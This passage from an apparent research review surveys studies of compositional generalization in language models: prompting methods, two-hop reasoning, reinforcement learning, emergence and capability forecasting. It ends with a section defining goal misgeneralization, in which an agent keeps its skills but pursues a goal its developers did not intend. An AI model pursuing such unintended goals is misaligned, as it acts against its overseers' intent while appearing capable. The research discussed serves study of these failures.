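The chain-of-thought prompt contained the same 14 translation examples, with their steps written out, but did not have the model divide the command first. With least-to-most prompting, the best model made 13 mistakes. In six of them it misapplied "twice" or "thrice" after "around", and in the other seven it treated "after" as "and".

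Memorized answers cannot explain the result, because the same model failed on most commands when prompted in the other two ways. But the researchers did much of a compositional learner's work themselves, by choosing 14 translation examples that cover everything SCAN's words mean and 8 others that in effect teach its grammar. The result shows that a model can carry out a compositional procedure once someone has explained it. Newer models that Fu and Liu fine-tuned on thousands of SCAN commands, without such a procedure, scored at most 23% on the length split.

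*Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) extended the method to CFQ's database questions. SCAN's grammar has only 20 rules, so a few examples can show how to divide any command. CFQ's questions are closer to ordinary English, so a short, fixed list of examples is less likely to show every way to divide them.

A model can still make mistakes after a problem has been divided correctly. Zhou and colleagues also asked the best model to join the last letters of a list of words, so that "thinking, machine" gives "ge". With least-to-most prompting, accuracy fell from 94.0% for four words to 74.0% for twelve. With chain-of-thought prompting, it fell from 84.2% to 31.8%. Under least-to-most prompting, the model nearly always identified the last letters correctly, but it sometimes dropped or repeated one when joining them.

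### The compositionality gap and accumulating errors

Ofir Press and colleagues defined the "compositionality gap" as the proportion of two-part questions that a model gets wrong, among those whose parts it can answer separately. For example, if a model knows both facts behind 800 questions and answers 480 correctly, its gap is 40%. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) write in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that Press and colleagues found a significant gap in several models. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) write in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* that the gap persisted in models with up to 175 billion parameters.

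*Faith and Fate* (2023), by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, examined longer chains of steps using multiplication, Einstein's puzzle (a logic puzzle about which person lives in which house) and a dynamic programming problem, where the solver builds a solution from the answers to smaller problems. The researchers tried both prompting models and training them, with and without the working written out. According to Balesni and colleagues' summary, transformers did worse as the problems became more complex.

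The paper also offered a theory of how errors accumulate. In a simple version, each of n steps has the same small probability ε of going wrong, and nothing repairs a mistake. The chance of a correct answer is then

P(correct) = (1 − ε)ⁿ.

A model with a 1% error rate per step gets 90% of ten-step problems right but only 37% of hundred-step problems. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% raises accuracy on hundred-step problems to 90%.

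The assumption that nothing repairs a mistake has become much less plausible. Developers now commonly train models by rewarding solutions that a program can verify. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) lists checking and correcting their own work among the abilities that models learn this way. A model with tools can also run its code or submit a proof to a checker. The leading models of late 2026 prove new mathematical theorems and write very large programs, both of which require long series of dependent steps. The 2023 results therefore describe older models, not the current limits of language models that use written reasoning and tools.

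### Two-hop questions

Latent composition has improved more slowly. Researchers usually study it with two-hop questions, which require a model to combine two facts. In "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", the first hop goes from the song to John Lennon, the "bridge", and the second from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Models often answer each hop correctly on its own but fail on the combined question when they have to answer immediately.

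A correct answer is hard to interpret because the song and Yoko Ono may appear together in the training data. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues removed questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in the training data. Balesni and colleagues interpret that work as showing that memorization explains much, but not all, of the success on two-hop questions.

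Balesni and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing 693 chains of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 chains, they fine-tuned models on both the separate facts and the two-hop questions, to show them what to do. For the other 243, they taught only the separate facts, in 30 different wordings, and then asked in which city Russ's spouse was born. All four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, recalled the separate facts and did well when they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they could not.

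The order of the layers cannot alone explain why accuracy is at chance. A model that stores the first fact in a later layer than the second finds the bridge too late to look up the answer, but with facts stored at random, the order would be right about half the time. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training the first facts into lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, and it did not help. An additional training signal that pushed a middle layer to represent the bridge did not help either. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

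It did succeed under three other conditions:

- **The two facts appeared in the same training document.** This is weak evidence of composing, because the model could learn to link Russ directly with Showing.
- **Both facts were in the prompt.** The model then had to combine them but not recall them.
- **One fact came from pretraining.** The researchers taught Llama 3 facts such as a fictional person's favorite programming language, and then asked who created that language. The model knew over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, and it got about 20% of the two-hop questions right.

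The third result is the best evidence that the model composed facts, since no document could have linked a fictional person to the answer. The ability was unreliable, though. Combining the facts every time would have given a score of about 65%, so the model combined them in roughly a third of the cases where it had both.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the bridge has to serve as both an output and an input. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output. To find Hay's birthplace, it needs "Hay" as an input, and its internal representation of the name may not suit both purposes. Writing the name down solves this, because the model then reads it as ordinary input. They left it to later research to explain why models did so much better with one invented and one real fact than with two invented ones.

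Other research attributes much of the failure to the second hop as well. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes experiments in which Llama 2 models reliably recalled the bridge but often failed to use it. The survey identifies the number of layers as the main bottleneck for latent reasoning. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a looped architecture, which passes the input through the same layers repeatedly so that different stages use the same kind of representation. This architecture resembles the universal transformer, whose shared weights had helped on PCFG SET.

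Dhar and colleagues found a similar gap between what a model represents and what it answers. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and the classifiers could tell better than chance whether one adjective-noun phrase implied another. This shows that the activations contained the information, but not that the models used it. The models' own answers were erratic. On one test, the F1 score of a Llama 2 model fell from 78 to 18 after the model was trained to follow instructions. Several models also got exactly the same score, which suggests they may have given one answer to every question.

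### Whether the model has practiced with the same facts

Karmim and colleagues tested whether a different kind of pretraining would close the gap. They invented 100,000 people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. They then trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on text about them. Every person had an ordinary biography, but only one group also appeared in text that combined two facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. The researchers fine-tuned the models on questions about 75% of this group, then tested them on both the remaining 25% and the people who had appeared only in biographies.

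| Additional pretraining text | Two-hop accuracy, people in that text | Two-hop accuracy, other people |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that named the friend | 2% | 2% |
| Sentences that did not name the friend | 54% | 1% |
| Both kinds of sentence, plus the same facts as structured data | 76% | 1% |

The models learned to answer new questions about people who had appeared in combined facts, but never about the others, even when they could recall most of the separate facts. The sentences that named the friend did not help by themselves. Karmim and colleagues suggest that these sentences taught the models direct associations, whereas a two-hop question leaves out the friend's name. A model of the same size with a Llama-style design gave similar results.

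They conclude that latent composition requires exposure to combined facts, which is too strong as a claim about all language models. Their largest model had 774 million parameters, and they tested it only without the additional text. Balesni and colleagues' fictional people had also never appeared in a combined fact, yet Llama 3 answered some questions about them. The programming languages that served as the bridge had presumably appeared in many contexts during pretraining, so exposure to the bridge may matter more than exposure to the person in the question.

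Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that two-hop reasoning can be hard even when a model doesn't have to recall anything. The prompt gave the birth years of three people and stated that three others were each born in the same year as one of them. The model had to give the birth year of one of those others, and guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch on one or two trillion tokens. The transformers with 8 billion parameters reached about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added. Allen-Zhu thinks larger models may well learn the skill, and recommends including simple two-hop examples early in pretraining.

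Much stronger models do better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) had models answer questions without written reasoning. One example asks who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium, which is 43, so the answer is the winner of the 1943 prize. Greenblatt chose types of questions where guessing the most common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time, and tried to avoid pairs of facts likely to occur together.

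| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four hops, every model scored at or near chance. The newer models' scores come from prompts that included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. This filler contains no information, but it gives the model more positions at which to compute. The filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two hops and from 18% to 34% on three. Gemini's scores are less certain than the others because its reasoning cannot be switched off. Greenblatt started its answer for it and counted any response that returned reasoning as wrong, but may have missed some hidden reasoning.

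Claude Opus 4.5 solved two-hop and three-hop problems perfectly when the prompt included the tables of facts and repeated both the tables and the problem. The failures of Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter models therefore do not reflect a limit on transformers in general.

Greenblatt also tested a January 2023 prediction by the researcher Leo Gao that models would continue to struggle to compose facts without written steps. One of Gao's test questions was which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The answer is lead (76 + 6 = 82). Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 80% of the time with filler, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed on all 128 attempts.

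These figures come from models available at the start of 2026 and are weak evidence of the best latent scores at the end of the year. They do show how different the two kinds of composition are. A model that cannot reliably connect four facts internally can still carry out a long proof or programming task by writing down intermediate results.

### Scale and coverage of combinations

Another possibility is that models only need to see enough combinations. A task with k slots and n options for each has nᵏ combinations, so no training set can contain them all when k is large. Researchers hope that a well-chosen sample will teach models the general rule.

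*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarizes *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025), which reports that more data and larger models can produce correct behavior on new combinations if the training data cover the possibilities well enough. The 2025 paper also gives theoretical results for tasks made of separate modules.

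*Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) studied training coverage in robots rather than language models. Including each option somewhere in training was not enough when the training set was small. But training on 16 of the 64 possible tasks, chosen to cover the relevant pairs of options, gave a 78.2% success rate on the remaining tasks. Training on all 64 gave 78.6% overall. With three slots and four options for each, 16 well-chosen tasks can include every pair, while covering every combination requires all 64.

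Coverage has limits. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) derives how much data a learner needs to cover a two-hop task with high probability. It also examines tasks whose steps do not form a simple tree, for example because an early input affects the result by more than one route. A paper by He and colleagues cites it as evidence that coverage is not always sufficient. Latent reasoning, in which a model works without written steps, can also require a prohibitive amount of data. Karmim and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Yao and colleagues that models can learn to make k hops this way, but that the training data they need grows exponentially with k.

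These results bear on somewhat different questions. The positive ones come from tasks in which each part contributes in a regular way and the experimenter can sample combinations systematically. Neither is guaranteed in ordinary text, where some facts occur in thousands of combinations and others in almost none. This may be why a model can compose facts well for famous people and badly for obscure ones.

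### Whether reinforcement learning teaches composition

After pretraining, developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and a reward makes successful answers more likely. Researchers do not yet know whether this teaches a model new ways to combine what it knows or makes it more reliable at combinations it could already produce.

Both Fu and Liu and He and colleagues used a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each problem, the model produces a group of answers, and answer i with reward rᵢ gets the score

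Âᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely. Suppose that 2 of 8 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The correct answers then score about 1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. If all 8 are wrong, they all equal the average, and the model gets no indication of which to prefer. With this kind of reward, a composition that a model never produces is therefore hard to learn.

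Fu and Liu's results fit this account. They measured how often a Llama model gave at least one correct answer in 1, 5 or 10 attempts.

| Test and training | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN length, imitation of correct answers | 11.0% | 20.7% | 23.8% |
| SCAN length, reinforcement learning | 23.9% | 24.2% | 24.4% |
| CFQ, hardest split, imitation | 77.9% | 82.2% | 83.3% |
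| CFQ, hardest split, reinforcement learning | 83.4% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

The rows for reinforcement learning show results from training with a reward that also gave partial credit for the right parts and structure. This training doubled the model's success on the first attempt at SCAN but hardly changed the result over ten attempts. Most of the solutions that became more likely were ones the model could already produce. The imitation-trained models' mistakes contained more fragments that were common in the training data, so reinforcement learning seems to have weakened the tendency to copy familiar patterns. Ten attempts are too few to rule out that reinforcement learning also made some very rare solutions more common.

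He and colleagues obtained a more hopeful result by changing the training problems. They used data-structure tasks, whose answers a program can check. An atomic task requires a single operation, such as inserting a number in a list, and a compound task requires several. For example, a model might start with [1, 2, 3] and have to insert 4 at position 2, delete the number at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, with positions counted from zero. The list becomes [1, 2, 4, 3], then [2, 4, 3] and finally [2, 5, 4, 3].

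They trained one copy of a model on atomic tasks and another on compound tasks, for the same number of steps. The main model was Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. The training problems had lengths of 5 to 10 and the tests went up to 30. They compared three kinds of composition:

- **Repeating one skill.** Atomic training improved the compound tasks only slightly.
- **Switching between skills.** With insertions and deletions mixed, atomic training gave little or no benefit on compound tasks. Two other models showed the same pattern.
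- **Combining separate branches.** Here the model had to keep several results and merge them later. After atomic training, it did almost perfectly on single operations, but its accuracy on compound tasks soon fell to nearly zero as they got longer. Compound training helped much more, though accuracy still dropped sharply.

Training on compound tasks generally preserved or improved performance on single operations, but models trained on single operations did not reliably learn to combine them. A small experiment in which models had to call software tools showed the same asymmetry.

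He and colleagues explain this with an upper bound on failure. Let ε be a model's error rate on the single operations it practiced. On a compound task with T steps,

P(failure) ≤ C · ε.

C is found by adding up each possible situation's probability at every step of a compound task, dividing by its frequency in atomic training, and taking the largest ratio. If each situation is as common in training as in the compound task, C equals T, the number of steps, so an error rate of 1% guarantees a failure rate of at most 20% over 20 steps. If some situation is ten times rarer in training than in the compound task, the bound rises to 200% and guarantees nothing. Branching tasks contain situations that never occur in atomic training, so even perfect performance on single operations doesn't guarantee success on those tasks.

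Success on compound tasks is also evidence about single operations. If a mistake in the first step always ruins the result, the error rate on first steps cannot be higher than the failure rate on whole tasks.

A 2025 experiment by Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can teach models to nest string-editing functions, much as PCFG SET requires. Differences in training data may explain the apparent conflict with Fu and Liu. Fu and Liu rewarded models for familiar combinations and tested them on withheld ones, whereas He and colleagues gave models direct practice in composing and tested them mainly on longer problems. But He and colleagues mainly compared accuracy rather than success over many attempts, so part of their gain could also come from models more reliably producing solutions they could already find. Transfer to tasks that needed skills missing from training was modest.

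Chen and colleagues found that models were more likely to solve mathematical problems within a given number of attempts when the problems came with a list of simpler sub-questions. They infer that the models already had the necessary knowledge but often could not combine it. However, the list spared the models from choosing the sub-questions, which is often the hardest part of a mathematical problem. Least-to-most prompting had given models similar help on SCAN. Chen and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning to train a second model to write the sub-questions, so that no person or stronger model has to provide them.

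### Asking a model for the rule

All these tests infer a model's compositional ability from its answers, and many rely on the tested combinations being new to it. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, object that correct answers don't show whether a model has understood how the parts fit together, and that the pretraining data may already include the supposedly new combinations. They propose showing a model all the data and asking it to write a program that expresses the rule.

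The task's input is a string of four letters, and its output is a grid of 16 cells, each containing a dot or a star. Each letter has two possible values and determines four of the cells. The model receives all 16 possible strings with their grids. A program can list all 16 answers, but one that captures the rule needs just one short entry for each value of each letter.

The researchers measure the size L of the table of entries that a program uses, counting every letter and cell in it. They add 20 for each string that the program gets wrong, because correcting it would take an entry with 4 letters and 16 cells. The ideal table has a size of 40, and the full list of answers has a size of 320. The score is

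C = 100 × (320 − L) / (320 − 40),

with values outside the range from 0 to 100 moved to the nearest end. A program with an ideal table and two wrong answers has L = 80 and scores about 86. A program that lists everything correctly scores 0.

The average scores depended heavily on which cells each letter controlled.

| Model | One row | A 2 × 2 block | One column | Random cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
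| o3-mini | 95.7 | 57.1 | 27.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9 | 43.0 | 30.4 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.7 | 47.6 | 14.7 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.8 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The rule is equally simple in all four cases, and in each, comparing two strings that differ in a single letter shows which cells change. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models relied on neighboring text, since writing out a grid puts the cells of a row next to each other but not the cells of a column. Even changing which letter controlled which row reduced DeepSeek-R1's score from 89.8 to 26.5.

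Models scored low for different reasons. On random cells, o3-mini's programs made almost no mistakes but mostly listed the answers. GPT-4o wrote compact programs that were wrong for nearly every string. Poor programming does not seem to explain the low scores, because four models wrote a correct program at least 98% of the time when given the rule in plain English.

The researchers also gave some models 8 of the 16 examples and asked for the missing outputs, as a traditional test would. The results often did not match the rule scores. With one row per letter, Qwen-Max got every new output right but scored only 46.7 for its rules. With blocks, a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 got 86.7% of the outputs right but scored 1.9 for its rules.

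Xu and colleagues acknowledge that producing an answer and stating a rule may be different processes. Most fluent English speakers, for example, could not write down the language's grammar. A low rule score is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot compose, but a high score is good evidence that it has found the structure in the data. The test does not need unseen combinations, but it depends on hand-written methods for measuring programs and has so far covered only one small task. Most of the models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores do not describe the models of late 2026, which are far better at writing programs.

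## Composition and the prediction of new capabilities, 2022 to 2026

Developers and evaluators would like to know before a release which tasks that combine skills a new model will manage, because it may have useful or dangerous abilities that its predecessor lacked. They can't predict this just from knowing that the current model can combine skills.

### Steady steps and sudden results

The earlier formula for accumulating errors also shows how steady improvement can look sudden. If a model gets each of ten independent steps right with probability p, it completes the whole task with probability p¹⁰.

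| Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 98% | 82% |

As step accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, task success hardly changes. On a test with 100 such tasks, the model would probably complete none at first and two or three later. But when step accuracy rises from 80% to 98%, task success rises from 11% to 82%. Someone who counted only completed tasks would see the model go from usually failing to usually succeeding, perhaps within one release, although step accuracy had not changed suddenly.

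In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) drew attention to jumps in performance between smaller and larger models. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Larger models do predictably better on many tasks, but Wei and colleagues argued that extrapolating from smaller models' scores is not enough to predict an emergent ability.

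Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2023), arguing that all-or-nothing scoring creates the jump. An answer with nine correct steps out of ten earns no credit, so the score stays near zero as the model improves, then rises steeply. With partial credit, the same model would seem to improve smoothly, as in the left column of the table. Sequence accuracy, the usual score on SCAN and PCFG SET, is also all-or-nothing, so a steep rise on those tests need not mean that a network has suddenly learned a rule.

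This explains many jumps, but the jumps still matter. A program with one wrong line may not run at all, so its user cares about the all-or-nothing score. Partial credit is still useful as an early warning, but only to evaluators who already know which task to watch and what its steps are.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others. Training runs that differ only in their random seed sometimes fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without it. The average over many runs can then rise gradually with model size, even though each run either succeeds or fails. If a larger size raised the share of successful runs from 20% to 60%, for instance, a developer who trained a single large model would still see only one of the two outcomes.

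### Composition as a cause of jumps

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) reports a jump during the training of a small diffusion model, a network that makes images by gradually removing noise. The model received a three-digit code for the shape, color and size of an object. The training images showed large red circles and three other kinds of object, each differing from a large red circle in one property. None showed a small blue triangle, which differs from all four kinds in at least two properties.

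The researchers used simple classifiers to judge the shape, color and size of each generated image, and multiplied the three probabilities to score the image. By the fourth pass through the training data, the model produced roughly the right shapes and sizes, but it strongly favored red until about the tenth pass. Around the 20th pass, it learned to use blue in new combinations that were one change away from a training image. Small blue triangles appeared suddenly around the 40th pass.

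When Okawa and colleagues added the three results instead of multiplying them, progress on small blue triangles looked smooth. They call this smooth curve deceptive, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues had argued that the all-or-nothing score was misleading. The two groups can agree about the arithmetic and still disagree about what counts as having the ability. For example, a small red triangle has two of the three requested properties but doesn't satisfy a request for a small blue triangle.

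Okawa and colleagues hypothesize that composition partly explains why large networks' abilities rise so steeply with size and computing power. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because it followed small models through training and did not compare models of different sizes. They also warn against applying the results directly to large models. The model learned color much later than shape and size, so much of the jump may have come from the delay in that one skill, and less from the multiplied effect of three skills improving together. A further experiment with photographs of faces only partly reproduced the order of learning.

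They also offer a simple formula. Suppose that a task requires n skills, that at each training step the model has probability p of learning any skill it still lacks, and that it never forgets one. After t steps, it has all n skills with probability

P(n) = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ.

The table shows the result when p is 10%.

| Training steps | One skill | All ten skills |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 1% |
| 20 | 88% | 27% |
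| 30 | 96% | 65% |
| 40 | 99% | 86% |

The number of steps the model needs to learn a set of skills grows slowly with the size of the set. The model has an even chance of knowing one particular skill after 7 steps, all ten skills in a set of ten after 26, and all hundred in a set of a hundred after 48. Okawa and colleagues infer that a model that keeps learning basic skills will have an "explosion of capabilities".

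That inference assumes that a model can combine any skills it has. But He and colleagues' models learned single operations almost perfectly and still did not learn to merge their results, and Balesni and colleagues' models could not connect invented facts without written steps. If a model also has to learn how to combine skills, the formula predicts that new abilities will appear earlier than they do.

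Small changes in the data can also matter. Okawa and colleagues varied the number of examples of one kind of object from 0 to 300. The model learned to change colors after about ten examples of a large blue circle, but it learned to change shapes only once the number of large red triangles passed a higher threshold. They suggest that developers may be able to keep a harmful ability out of a model without removing every relevant image, as long as few enough remain. But the two thresholds differed even in this tiny world, so a developer would need to know the threshold for the ability in question before relying on this.

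*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) gives a theoretical account of emergence in which the ability to combine skills plays an important role. Arora and Goyal then helped design a test of that ability.

### More combinations than anyone can test

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model can combine skills. An evaluator starts with a list of N skills, repeatedly picks k of them at random, and asks the model to write a text that uses all k. The number of possible sets grows roughly like Nᵏ. Yu and colleagues argue that even for modest k, the model will very probably have to write something significantly different from any text in its training data. Memorization is therefore an unlikely explanation for success, even if evaluators can't see the training data. They tried a version of the test on popular chatbots and report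 mostly expected results, with some surprises.

The same growth makes it impractical to test every combination. With 100 skills taken four at a time, there are

100! / (4! × 96!) = 3,921,225 sets.

At one test per second, trying each set once would take 45 days. With five skills at a time, there are more than 75 million sets.

Evaluators can test a random sample instead, which works well for estimating an average. If a model succeeds on all of 10,000 randomly chosen sets of four skills, evaluators can be 95% confident that it fails on at most about 0.03% of all sets. That could still be nearly 1,200 sets, and they would not know which ones. A sample is even less useful for finding a dangerous ability that depends on one particular set of four skills, because 10,000 random tests have only about a 1 in 400 chance of including that set.

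These numbers overstate the problem if most failures come from two skills that don't work well together. There are only 4,950 pairs, and each set of four skills contains six, so 825 carefully chosen sets can cover them all. The robot experiment described earlier is somewhat encouraging, since training on 16 tasks that covered the relevant pairs worked about as well as training on all 64. However, a robot's designers know which options it has, while nobody has a complete list of a language model's skills. Covering every pair also would not reveal a problem that arises only when three or four skills are combined.

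### Right once and right every time

A single success with a combination also doesn't show that a model will succeed again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests this with 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front aren't steaming. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers asked them repeatedly. The table gives the results for the five best of 18 models.

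| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Families solved when one success in four tries was enough | 100% |
| Families solved consistently, across repeated tries and variants | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

Across all 18 models, the gap between the last two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. A model that can solve a problem can therefore still be a poor choice for a job that requires solving it every time.

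The results also show a weakness in the ten-step calculation. Each family required 16 answers, four tries at each of four variants. A model that was right 97% of the time and made independent mistakes would get all 16 right in only 61% of families. The best models did much better than this, which suggests that their mistakes clustered in certain questions. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped far less than it did with text and symbols. When mistakes cluster, predictions based on average accuracy per step will be too low for tasks that avoid the model's weaknesses and too high for tasks that depend on them.

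The researchers designed each original question to test a single skill, so these failures are not failures to compose. They also chose questions that at least one of five models had answered wrongly at least once in four tries, and where a wrong answer would look absurd to a person. The exam therefore shows that strong models have weak spots in elementary skills, but not how often people run into them in ordinary use. These weak spots matter for composition because a long task may include one of these skills as a step.

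### The case for predictability

Forecasts seem more accurate when they predict averages over many tests. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found that the highest score had risen in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

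Using data from September 1, 2026, Epoch AI projected that a new record-setting model in mid-November would score 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on November 9 and scored 174, the top of that interval, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They note that this was above the trend but only one data point. The comparison is approximate because Epoch AI had changed its method in the meantime, which moved scores by about one point on average.

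A steady index is compatible with a steep rise on a single test. To relate the two, Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability on the index, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how steeply scores rise. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Two benchmarks, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, have the same difficulty but different slopes. A model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 to do the same on WeirdML. If the index rises by 14 points a year, the best models would need about 11 months for the first and two and a half years for the second. An evaluator who knows a benchmark's difficulty and slope can therefore expect a fast rise before it happens.

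When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the METR Time Horizon, according to Epoch AI's guide. The time horizon measures the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes a person. The multi-step arithmetic shows how steady improvement could produce such doublings. With a 1% error rate per step and no corrections, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and halving the error rate doubles this to 138. Epoch AI does not offer this as the explanation, and models that check their own work can do better, but the arithmetic shows that composition can make progress regular as well as sudden.

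Models also tend to rank similarly across benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 between pairs covering different subjects. Sun and colleagues found a much lower average agreement of 0.22 between compositional tests, but the two studies used different measures. Epoch AI also compared models released years apart, and a model from 2025 will score above one from 2019 on almost any benchmark.

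Measuring the steps of a particular composed task directly may be the best approach. If a model completes each of ten steps 90% of the time and its successor is likely to reach 98%, then even before any model has done the whole task reliably, evaluators can expect success on it to rise from roughly 35% to 82%. They can then test a few complete tasks to see whether the steps interfere with each other or whether the model corrects its own mistakes.

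### Where the forecasts stop working

General trends are less useful for predicting performance on any single task. In Epoch AI's data from 2025, three models had almost the same index score, about 138.6, but scored 40%, 64% and 73% on the same set of competition mathematics problems. This example is extreme, but no index that averages over many skills can show which ones a model has. Epoch AI cautions that a highly specialized model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field.

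The same problem affects the best models. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra ranked first on the overall index and set a record in mathematics but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

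The general trend can also change. Before the first reasoning models, the highest score had been rising by only 6 points a year. Extending that older trend to November 2026 gives a score of about 146, which is 28 points below Claude Fable 5.2's score. A forecaster in early 2024 could have measured the trend correctly and still missed most of the later progress, because developers found a new way to train and use models.

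Forecasting a single benchmark with Epoch AI's formula requires estimating the benchmark's difficulty and slope, which is hard when scores are near zero. Forecasts are therefore least reliable for tasks that no model can do yet, where a new ability would be most surprising. Measuring a task's steps separately helps only if someone has thought of the task and knows how to divide it up.

Researchers still treat predicting new capabilities as an open problem. *Combining Theory and Benchmarks* was a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2026. Its organizers wrote that current benchmarks measure performance but do not establish which capabilities a model has or when new ones will appear. They asked for work on predicting how capabilities "interact, transfer, and combine across tasks".

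## Goal misgeneralization compared with failures to compose, 2021 to 2026

Predicting what an AI system will be able to do isn't enough to predict what it will do. In goal misgeneralization, an agent (a system that takes actions) keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its developers didn't intend. This differs from capability misgeneralization, where the agent becomes incompetent.

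Goal misgeneralization and failures to compose both occur on out-of-distribution data. But the two 2022 papers that defined goal misgeneralization relate it to shortcuts and accidental correlations, and neither cites SCAN, PCFG SET or any other compositional test. Neither paper measured compositional ability and goal misgeneralization in the same system, so the connection between them is inferred from similarities between the experiments.

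### Two definitions

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A 2021 version of their paper called it "objective robustness failure". By their definition, it occurs when an agent that learned to maximize a reward R gets little of that reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize some other reward, R′.

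To make this precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path, τ. Either the agent was trying to reach a goal, or it was a "device" that followed fixed reactions to whatever was in front of it. Each explanation gives the path a probability, averaged over the possible goals R or devices d:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

Here η is how plausible we consider each goal or device before we observe the path. The agent's goal has misgeneralized if the agent gets low reward and p_agt is larger than p_dev on average.

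Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on scripted paths through a grid. A path straight to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, the same as a path to its new location. A mostly random path had a probability of 0.07. The formula therefore distinguishes purposeful from aimless movement, and the reward can be used to tell whether the goal pursued was the intended one. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, where it is also hard to say which goals are plausible.

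*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the term for any learning system. A model is capable of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well, and its behavior is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of the intended task, but its behavior is consistent only with some other goal. The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally.

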